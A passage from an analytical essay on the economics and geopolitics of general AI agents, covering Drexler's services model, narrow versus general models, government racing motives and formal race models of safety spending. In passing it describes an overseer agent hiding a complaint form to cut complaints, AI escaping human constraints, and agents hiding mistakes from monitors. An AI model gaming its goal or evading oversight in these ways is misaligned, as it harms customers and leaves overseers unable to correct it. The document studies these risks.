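A network of services might itself act as an agent, which seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Carlsmith's automated chief executive is an agent that someone deliberately assembles from separate systems that predict, plan and delegate. Ngo describes how such an agent could arise more gradually. Combining services to do unfamiliar work requires a broad understanding of the world, so a company might train an overseer to combine them. If the overseer pursues a goal, it can use all the other services to achieve it.

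Suppose the billing company trains an overseer to reduce complaints, and gives it separate services to repair code, issue refunds and edit the website. The overseer might learn that the easiest way to reduce complaints is to make the complaint form hard to find. Each service would have done its bounded task correctly. Drexler acknowledges the problem. He writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that avoiding such behaviour needs more study. He would probably build the overseer out of bounded services too. Ngo anticipates this reply, and thinks the disagreement would then be about whether that design could compete.

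### Narrow and general systems in use

Drexler's expectations about how developers would build AI have held up less well than his account of how customers would use it. He wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge. His report came out shortly before GPT-2, an early general language model from OpenAI. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that the report therefore does not cover foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

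General models have since replaced specialised ones in work that seemed well suited to specialised models. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with two systems built for mathematics. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general model, reached the gold-medal standard working from the problems in ordinary language.

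Narrow systems remain valuable elsewhere. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company says they are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI did not increase false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in a late-stage trial had received a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Approval is still years away, so this is weaker evidence than the other two examples.

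A car makes driving decisions continuously, so even a small difference in running cost adds up. Narrow systems are also easier to test. Researchers could run a trial of AI breast screening because the system did the same job for every woman. Even designing a trial would be difficult for an agent that might do anything in a hospital. However, California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. A broader understanding of the world might help in such situations, though it would not necessarily make the cars safer overall.

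Cost also favours smaller models inside agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, argues that most of an agent's requests to its language model are repetitive and narrow, such as filling in the inputs for software. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A company can record the requests its agent makes to a large model and use them to train a small replacement. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones for difficult reasoning, very long documents and judgements that affect safety.

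These recommendations don't establish what most companies do. The position paper also cites opposing evidence that large models outperform small ones of the same generation on many specialised language tasks, even small ones trained only for the task. A small model also isn't necessarily narrow or independent of larger ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a family of small reasoning models on the output of its large general one, so someone still had to pay for the large model first.

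Buyers also have to weigh cost against ability. Suppose a cheap model completes 60 percent of a company's programming tasks at 10 cents an attempt, and an expensive one completes 80 percent at $1 an attempt. The cheap model is much better value if failures cost nothing beyond the attempt. But if each failure also wastes more than $4.50 of a programmer's time, which can be just a few minutes, the expensive model costs less overall.

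A company that can detect failures automatically can try the cheap model first and send only the failures to the expensive one. It then pays 50 cents per task on average and should complete at least as many tasks as with the expensive model alone. This is close to what the small-model researchers propose. It is a reason to mix cheap and expensive models, but it doesn't show that a model built only for programming would do better than either.

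### General models with limited jobs

The usual commercial agent in 2025 was a general model given a limited job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who work on AI agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. In 16 of the 20, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. In the survey, 68 percent of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent took fewer than five. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports, from the same research, that 70 percent relied on instructing an off-the-shelf model instead of retraining one. For these companies, the adaptation cost *a* had fallen to roughly the cost of writing and testing instructions.

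So buyers have mostly chosen general models, as the cost comparison predicts, but they use them for bounded services, much as Drexler expected. This supports only part of the claim that a general agent is worth more than a set of narrow systems. Economies of scope give developers a reason to build a model with many abilities, but they give no one a reason to want a model with open-ended goals. A general model can serve many customers by doing a limited job for each. The billing company benefits if its agent also understands contract law, because some faults involve contracts. It gains nothing if the agent finishes the repair and keeps looking for other ways to increase the company's income, and it would have to pay for the extra computing.

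The limits on agents could loosen. Pan and colleagues found that teams restricted their agents to make them more reliable, and *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* attributes the restrictions to models that could not yet work alone for long. If these weaknesses are the main reason for the limits, teams will give better models longer and less specific jobs. In 2026, OpenAI's users were already giving its agent tasks of more than an hour. But a longer job can still have a definite end, and a company may want to limit what an agent can spend or access even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

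Some buyers will want open-ended goals anyway. Hadfield and Koh give the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, which leaves almost every decision to the agent, including what to sell and whom to deal with. Ngo expects the same pressure at the top of companies. Once chief executives can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, shareholders may see no reason to keep them, and the system might inherit a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler, by contrast, expects senior people to keep their authority, because handing it over would bring growing risks for little benefit. Far fewer customers need an agent to run a company than to answer letters, but a few agents running companies could still control a lot of money.

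General models also make it easy to turn a bounded product into a broad agent. Carlsmith notes that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation, and a model keeps what it learned even when a company uses it only to fix bills. The model is limited to that job mostly by instructions, permissions and step limits, which its owner could change in an afternoon. Nobody could turn a system that only reads mammograms into a broad agent that way. Because most products are built on a few base models, a flaw in one could spread through much of the economy, although the small number of developers also gives regulators fewer companies to watch.

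## Why do governments want general agents?

Governments buy AI for office work much as companies do, but they also have other reasons to want capable agents in their own countries. Agents could speed up economic growth, which would raise tax revenue, and could strengthen the armed forces. Many officials worry more about another country getting better agents first. That fear matters most for the risk of losing control, because it can lead a government to accept dangers it would not accept for the sake of growth.

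### Growth and tax revenue

If a government takes a fixed share of national income, its revenue grows as fast as the economy. At the median growth rates in Sytsma's simulations, it would have about 1.7 times as much to spend by 2045 with agents as with tools, without raising any tax rate. Agents are probably most attractive to governments of countries with a shrinking workforce, where they could do work that there are no longer enough people to do.

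Tax revenue might not keep up with the economy, because many governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, with 60 in wages taxed at 30 percent and 40 in profits taxed at 15 percent. The government collects 24. If agents double national income but the whole increase goes to profits, it collects 39, only 63 percent more. To keep pace with the economy, it would have to raise the tax on profits to about 21 percent, and some companies might respond by moving their agents abroad.

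The size of the gain is also in dispute. Sytsma cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who has suggested that general AI could bring growth of about 5 percent a year. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points over a decade. A finance minister who believed Acemoglu would have little reason to take serious risks to get agents.

### How much risk is growth worth?

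The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much danger a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides how long to run a powerful AI on everyone's behalf. (The journal version is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.) For each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and there is a hazard rate *δ* that everyone dies. After *T* years:

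consumption: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival: S = e^(−δT)

The planner should keep the AI running until consumption reaches the level c* at which:

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the benefit a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the benefit of consuming slightly more. Their combination, v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

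One more year of AI brings a gain of g and a loss of δ × v. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. Eventually the loss equals the gain, and the planner switches the AI off.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which Jones describes with a number, γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Jones assumes the AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, so the planner stops when v reaches 10.

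| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life (today's consumption = 1) | 6 + ln c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption when the planner stops | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years the AI runs | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% |

Both planners start from the same value of life and face the same danger, but one accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other about one in 25. These results are very sensitive to the 1 percent annual risk, which Jones made up. At 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so neither planner would switch the AI on.

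Jones prefers values of γ above 1, as do most economists who work on such questions. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 2, consumption can add only a limited amount to welfare, so even infinite consumption isn't worth much more than fast growth.

The picture changes if AI also lets people live longer. In a second model, the planner makes one decision and faces one risk of extinction, at the moment of adopting the AI. With γ at 2 and Jones's other values, total welfare is:

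U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where *m* is the share of people who die each year. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and m is 1 percent, which gives a welfare of 325. Raising growth to 10 percent increases it to only 342, so the planner should accept a risk of at most 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. If the AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and welfare rises to 458. The most the planner should accept is then 29 percent. Another dollar means less to a person who is already rich, but another year of life does not lose its value in the same way.

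Some of that 29 percent arises because Jones's planner counts a larger population as a gain, and more people are alive at any time when people live longer. The planner also considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would think the chance of extinction much worse and would accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

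Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. That is one researcher's opinion, but if it were right, a planner with γ at 2 should refuse the AI if the benefit were growth alone, and might accept it if the benefit were longer lives. Poorer people would gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to be more willing to take the risk. If growth were all that mattered, the governments of poor countries might therefore want agents sooner than those of rich countries.

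### Military advantage

Speed is the most familiar military argument for agents. If a defence system detects an incoming drone 20 seconds before impact, and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve a shot, the system has 5 seconds for everything else. Without the officer, it has all 20. Amdahl's law applies here too, but in war the side that removes people first may destroy the other.

Agents also let militaries use more weapons at once. A force of 10,000 drones needs 10,000 trained pilots if each drone has its own, but only 200 people if each person can supervise 50 drones. An army that depends less on people can expand without recruiting, and it loses fewer soldiers, which makes a war easier to justify at home.

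Soldiers are also a check on their government, because they can refuse an unlawful order. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a very powerful military AI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. A government that wanted agents because they always obey might not welcome such principles.

In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), DefenseScoop reports that the US military plans a new command for autonomous warfare, which would unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. According to a memo of 30 November, it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. This is good evidence that armed forces want autonomy, but weaker evidence that they want generality, because a drone that intercepts other drones can be as narrow as a driverless car. A general agent would be more useful for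 planning a campaign, supplying an army or breaking into an enemy's networks, where the work changes from day to day and no one can list the tasks beforehand.

In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how this will work. The word "involved" could describe an officer who approves every shot or one who switches the system on in the morning, and only the first would slow an army down much.

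### Fear of a rival's lead

A country can benefit from faster economic growth even if its rival grows just as fast, but the value of its military strength depends on how strong its rival is. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of military strength and agents would add 50. If both build agents, each has 150 and neither is safer than before. If only one does, the other has 100 units against 150. Each government can therefore see good reason to build agents even if it expects no benefit from both countries having them.

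Delay is also more dangerous when a government wants agents to gain an advantage over rivals. A government that wants them only for growth can wait a year, lose some income and still get most of the benefit later. One that falls behind in a race may never catch up, if the winner can use its lead to stop it. No lead is obviously big enough, so a defence ministry can't stop while the other side keeps going, unlike Jones's planner, who stops when people are rich enough.

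International relations scholars call a related problem the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself looks like a threat to its neighbour, which responds in kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. A cautious defence planner who can't measure a rival's progress will tend to assume the rival is doing well.

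A large lead in ordinary military AI would not necessarily be decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improved too suddenly for others to copy them in time and it could defeat nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that AI could defeat deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed countries have less to fear from coming second than their officials say.

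### What governments said and did in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has expressed this fear more clearly than any other official. Curi and colleagues report that he said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026) reports that his examples of what would no longer matter, in the same speech, included a $1.5 trillion defence budget. Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in June he had already called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI.

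Bessent was talking about AI in general, not specifically about broadly goal-directed agents. But a country determined to stay ahead in AI has little reason to hold back its most capable systems, and in 2026 those worked as agents.

The Miami Herald reports that in April Bessent put the American lead over China at only three to six months. If he was right, the United States would probably fall behind if it paused alone for a year. This makes his objection to a unilateral pause fairly strong, but the objection applies to a pause by both countries only if China would refuse one or cheat. He has also described the lead as a source of bargaining power. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead.

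The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a planned dialogue in which the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi had agreed in September on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. But at the time Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A warning channel slows neither country down, which may be why they could agree on it.

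The American government depends on private companies for its lead in AI, and those companies don't always share its goals. The Miami Herald mentions that Anthropic clashed with Washington over the company's role in military work. Yet when Bessent estimated the lead, he also praised Anthropic's Mythos model as a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead. Officials who think the lead is worth almost anything have a reason to resist a supplier's limits on military use, but they can't easily do without the supplier.

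China's plans put more emphasis on using AI widely. In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the State Council set adoption targets of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030 for new smart devices and agents. The targets show that the government sees agents as a normal part of the economy. But they combine agents with devices such as phones, so they don't specify how many agents the government wants or how much freedom it would give them.

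Chinese institutions have also become more open about the danger. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That same month, the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The essay doesn't set policy, and a government can fear losing control of agents and still want them everywhere. But the essay makes it harder to argue that China would never consider restraint because its leaders don't recognise the problem.

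Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes, and they cite the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the narrative of such a race almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. They add that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and China may decide that it has to race if American officials act as if it already is.

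In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain hopes to turn this into an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Burnham may just be more worried than Bessent, but Britain also has less to lose from a common rule. It is unlikely to win a race against America and China, so a limit that bound everyone would do little to reduce its influence and could protect it from the winner.

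### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

A government wants an agent that follows its orders. If the race to superintelligence produces one that doesn't, the government has funded a threat to itself. Katzke and Futerman build on this to argue that the usual reasons for racing are reasons not to race.

Governments need to build superintelligence first only if it would give whoever did so a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it. The harm from losing control of it would therefore be as large as the advantage from keeping control.

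Such a race would also make losing control more likely. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match gradual progress. A sudden jump leaves researchers very little time to find out whether their methods for controlling weaker systems still work. Competition also draws money and staff away from control research.

Even a system that stayed under control could ruin its owner's plans. Rivals who expected to lose the race might attack data centres or chip factories before the winner finished. Better secrecy would not remove this risk, because rivals who couldn't keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack. The few people in command of the system would also have enough power to overthrow their own government, so winning the race could end a country's democracy.

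Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that America could lose the race, start a war or help create an AI that nobody controls. They draw on Katzke and Futerman's paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their most useful addition is that no state benefits when its rival loses control of its AI. If America solved the alignment problem, it would therefore gain by sharing the solution with China, just as it told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing it would not require either country to trust the other to slow down.

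These arguments are strongest against a deliberate sprint to superintelligence and weaker against a government that wants faster growth, better drones and a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction, and in 2024 they thought most American politicians wanted only a general lead. No single step would look suicidal, and a government could keep taking such steps for years. By the time the agents were powerful enough to threaten the government, it might depend on them too much to stop.

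Some people think racing could make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could later use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China does not attack first and the American government chooses to use the lead that way. Bessent's estimate would put the lead at only three to six months.

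A government might understand the danger and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American officials believe that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They also believe that if America doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. If the officials think a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction, they will build, because they see a 10 percent chance of disaster if they do and a 20 percent chance if they don't.

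Jones's planner has no rival, and adding one to his second model raises the risk the planner would accept. Without one, with γ at 2 and no gain in life expectancy, the planner would accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent. Suppose that refusing the AI brings a 20 percent chance that a rival wins, and that building it removes that chance. The acceptable risk then rises to about 24 percent if the planner counts a rival's victory as equal to extinction, or about 14 percent if the planner counts it as half as bad.

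A great deal depends on how bad officials think defeat would be. Most citizens would presumably rather live under a foreign power than die, but officials whose job is to protect the state may see less difference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. By contrast, when scientists considered during the Second World War whether an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

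The 20 percent in Katzke and Futerman's example could also change. If China would build mainly because it expected America to, a credible promise of American restraint would lower the figure. If it fell below 10 percent, the same officials would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman believe both countries would prefer mutual restraint to racing, provided each could verify what the other was doing.

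The 10 percent risk is also the officials' own estimate, and it may be too low. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. An official who put the risk of losing control at 1 percent would want to build superintelligence even if there were only a 2 percent chance that China would.

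## How does a race change what a developer spends on safety?

Even when a government decides to race, the companies that build the agents decide how carefully to do it. A developer that has just trained a new agent could release it at once, or spend two months checking whether it hides mistakes from its monitors. The checks use staff and computing power that could go into the next agent, and they give rivals two months to catch up. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice, but none uses data on what companies spend. The models can therefore show why a race might lead developers to spend less on safety, but not how much any developer has cut.

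### What a lead is worth

Much of the later work starts from a simple model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. With probability *s* the AI works, and the winner gets a payoff of 1 while each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. An official who thinks China winning would be as bad as human extinction has an enmity of 1.

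Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than d below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of just under s − d. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile if:

s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because it gets nothing after a disaster, but it also wants to win. It therefore chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d is at least e.

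With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but staying behind is already worth 0.2 to it because it values a rival's success at half its own. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would choose a safety of just under 0.4 and win, because staying behind would be worth only 0.3. At e = 1, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety of only 0.2.

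If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3. At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster is 2/3. At e = 0.5, the average risk falls to 5/12, or about 42 percent. This is partly because the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution in a quarter of races.

Sharing the prize works much like lowering the enmity (e) between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every team to donate part of its winnings. If the winner gives away half, and the losers value donations as much as winnings of the same size, e effectively falls from 1 to 0.5.

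### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about capabilities. For the same two teams, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race. Suppose both teams take every precaution and e is 0.5, so winning is worth 0.5 more to each team than losing. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces a 1 percent chance of disaster, which takes away 0.005, so the cut brings no net gain. At e = 1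 the gain from a better chance of winning is twice as large, and both teams keep cutting until the risk of disaster reaches 50 percent.

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know their own or everyone's. When enmity is 0.5, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own, because a team that sees it is well ahead can be careful and still win. But when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, the risk rises from 33 percent if teams know only their own capability to 42 percent if they know everyone's.

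These results assume that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes this assumption, giving a team slightly behind a fair chance of winning. States that learn about each other's capabilities may then find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Luck probably matters enough in AI research to make this model the better guide, though no one has measured how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

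More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With five teams instead of two, the average lead falls from one-third to one-sixth, and at e = 1 the risk rises from 67 to 83 percent when capabilities are public. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

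### Time as a precaution

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead studies how fast developers go, so the main precaution is taking more time. Gan's model covers a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

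Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research, with baseline shares of 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Using four times as much of it for capability research makes capability grow twice as fast. The same amount also goes ten times as far at the end of the takeoff as at the start, because AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. With the baseline shares, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the progress happens in the last three months.

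The hazard rate, which here is the monthly chance of a catastrophe or loss of control, is:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718, not enmity. F is capability, and F′ is how fast it is rising. h(F) is the danger of using a system that capable, and k(F) × F′ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline share adds about 1 to S, which cuts the hazard by nearly two-thirds at every later level of capability.

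Slowing down lets more safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks of each system. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add danger, and no developer in the model would do it.

Three developers compete for a prize, such as commercial leadership, that is worth as much as everything else they have at stake combined. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A developer with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

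Let V be the percentage by which the chance of surviving the takeoff would rise if all three developers took a month longer. If only one of them does, the chance rises by V/3. That developer loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because later income is worth less, and another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. It therefore waits only if:

V/3 ≥ 0.25 + 2.5, or V ≥ 8.25

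Under a common rule, all three wait together. Survival improves by the full V and no one falls behind, so waiting is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25. For *N* developers, with a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the total stakes, and a number *κ* for how strongly the contest rewards speed, the general conditions are:

racing: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

common rule: V ≥ r

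So two forces make racing developers hurry. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that a developer that waits alone also makes its rivals safer but gets nothing for it, just as part of the danger it creates by hurrying falls on them. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Gan removes each force in turn:

| | Smallest V worth a month's delay | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
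|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, no externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the safety benefit gives three times as much weight to any loss in the contest. This makes it hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which of the two is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent. Gan averages the two figures to get 65 percent.

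Even a research share of 0.06 percent would, after 69 months, give a developer more computing power for research than it had in total at the start, because doubling every six months would have multiplied its computing power nearly 2,900 times. A rule this strict would also have to hold for almost six years. If it could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the best version of the rule would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

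The common rule in this model is the one that is best for the developers, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the rest of the world. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a standard market failure, in which companies spend too little on preventing harms that fall mostly on other people. A government that counted those harms would presumably want development to go even slower.

### Requiring more safety research

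Gan also calculates what happens if every developer must give 25 percent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 percent. Safety knowledge then builds up about 1.6 times as fast. But the developers respond by putting the remaining 75 percent into research on more capable AI, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If they also follow a common rule on research, the chance is 4.1 percent.

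Developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive, because hurrying is then less dangerous. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Racing developers instead raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

This response is probably too strong. In the model, developers earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose nothing by taking computing power away from those customers. Real companies depend on that income. The same assumption means the model can't show whether racing shrinks safety budgets. If developers could choose their safety share, they would move all their customers' computing power into safety, so Gan has to fix the share. The model does show how a race could use up the time that safety research needs, even if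 no one cuts its budget.

A rule could block the response by also protecting customers' share. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests requiring at least 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for outside customers, which would leave 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, a 5 percent research share for every developer lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, even with only 5 percent for safety.

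### One careful developer

If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent on its own, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, and this reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule at the same share would achieve. Most of the reduction comes from the careful developer's own system, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not slowed at all.

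The rivals have little reason to do more, because they are still competing with each other and each still gets only a third of the benefit of its own restraint. When one developer slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers, the threshold is a prize three times that worth. Gan assumes exactly this ratio, so the baseline gives no reason to expect either response to a small change.

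Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about what a single developer can achieve by slowing down. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more carefully should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The disagreement matters to any company that hopes to lead by example, and it depends on how much rivals slow down when the pressure on them eases. In both models, the commitment must be credible. In Gan's, a voluntary pledge to go at the common rule's pace would not last, because each developer could gain by breaking it. Gan's developers also choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*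 (2026) they can pause and restart in response to each other.

If every developer published all its findings about capability immediately, the group's average research share would fall to 0.06 percent, a much larger drop than one developer's restraint produces. All developers would work at the same frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also make every system more dangerous, including its own. If one developer slowed down, it would delay everyone by a third as much as if the whole group slowed down, and it would reduce the danger in the same proportion. It would therefore make the same trade-off between delay and danger as under a common rule.

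This is compatible with the finding that teams are safest when they know least, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot share that strength, while Gan's developers receive the discoveries themselves. A company that published its test scores but kept its methods secret might show rivals that the race is close without reducing the value of winning.

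Real releases fall short of full publication. Developers may keep their best work private, and a delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start, which restores part of the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, who are not in the model. Gan also assumes that the shared frontier moves at the developers' average pace, so pooling their discoveries does not speed up progress. In practice, three groups that read each other's work might well progress faster than any of them would alone, at least until they cut their research budgets.

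### What the calibration assumes

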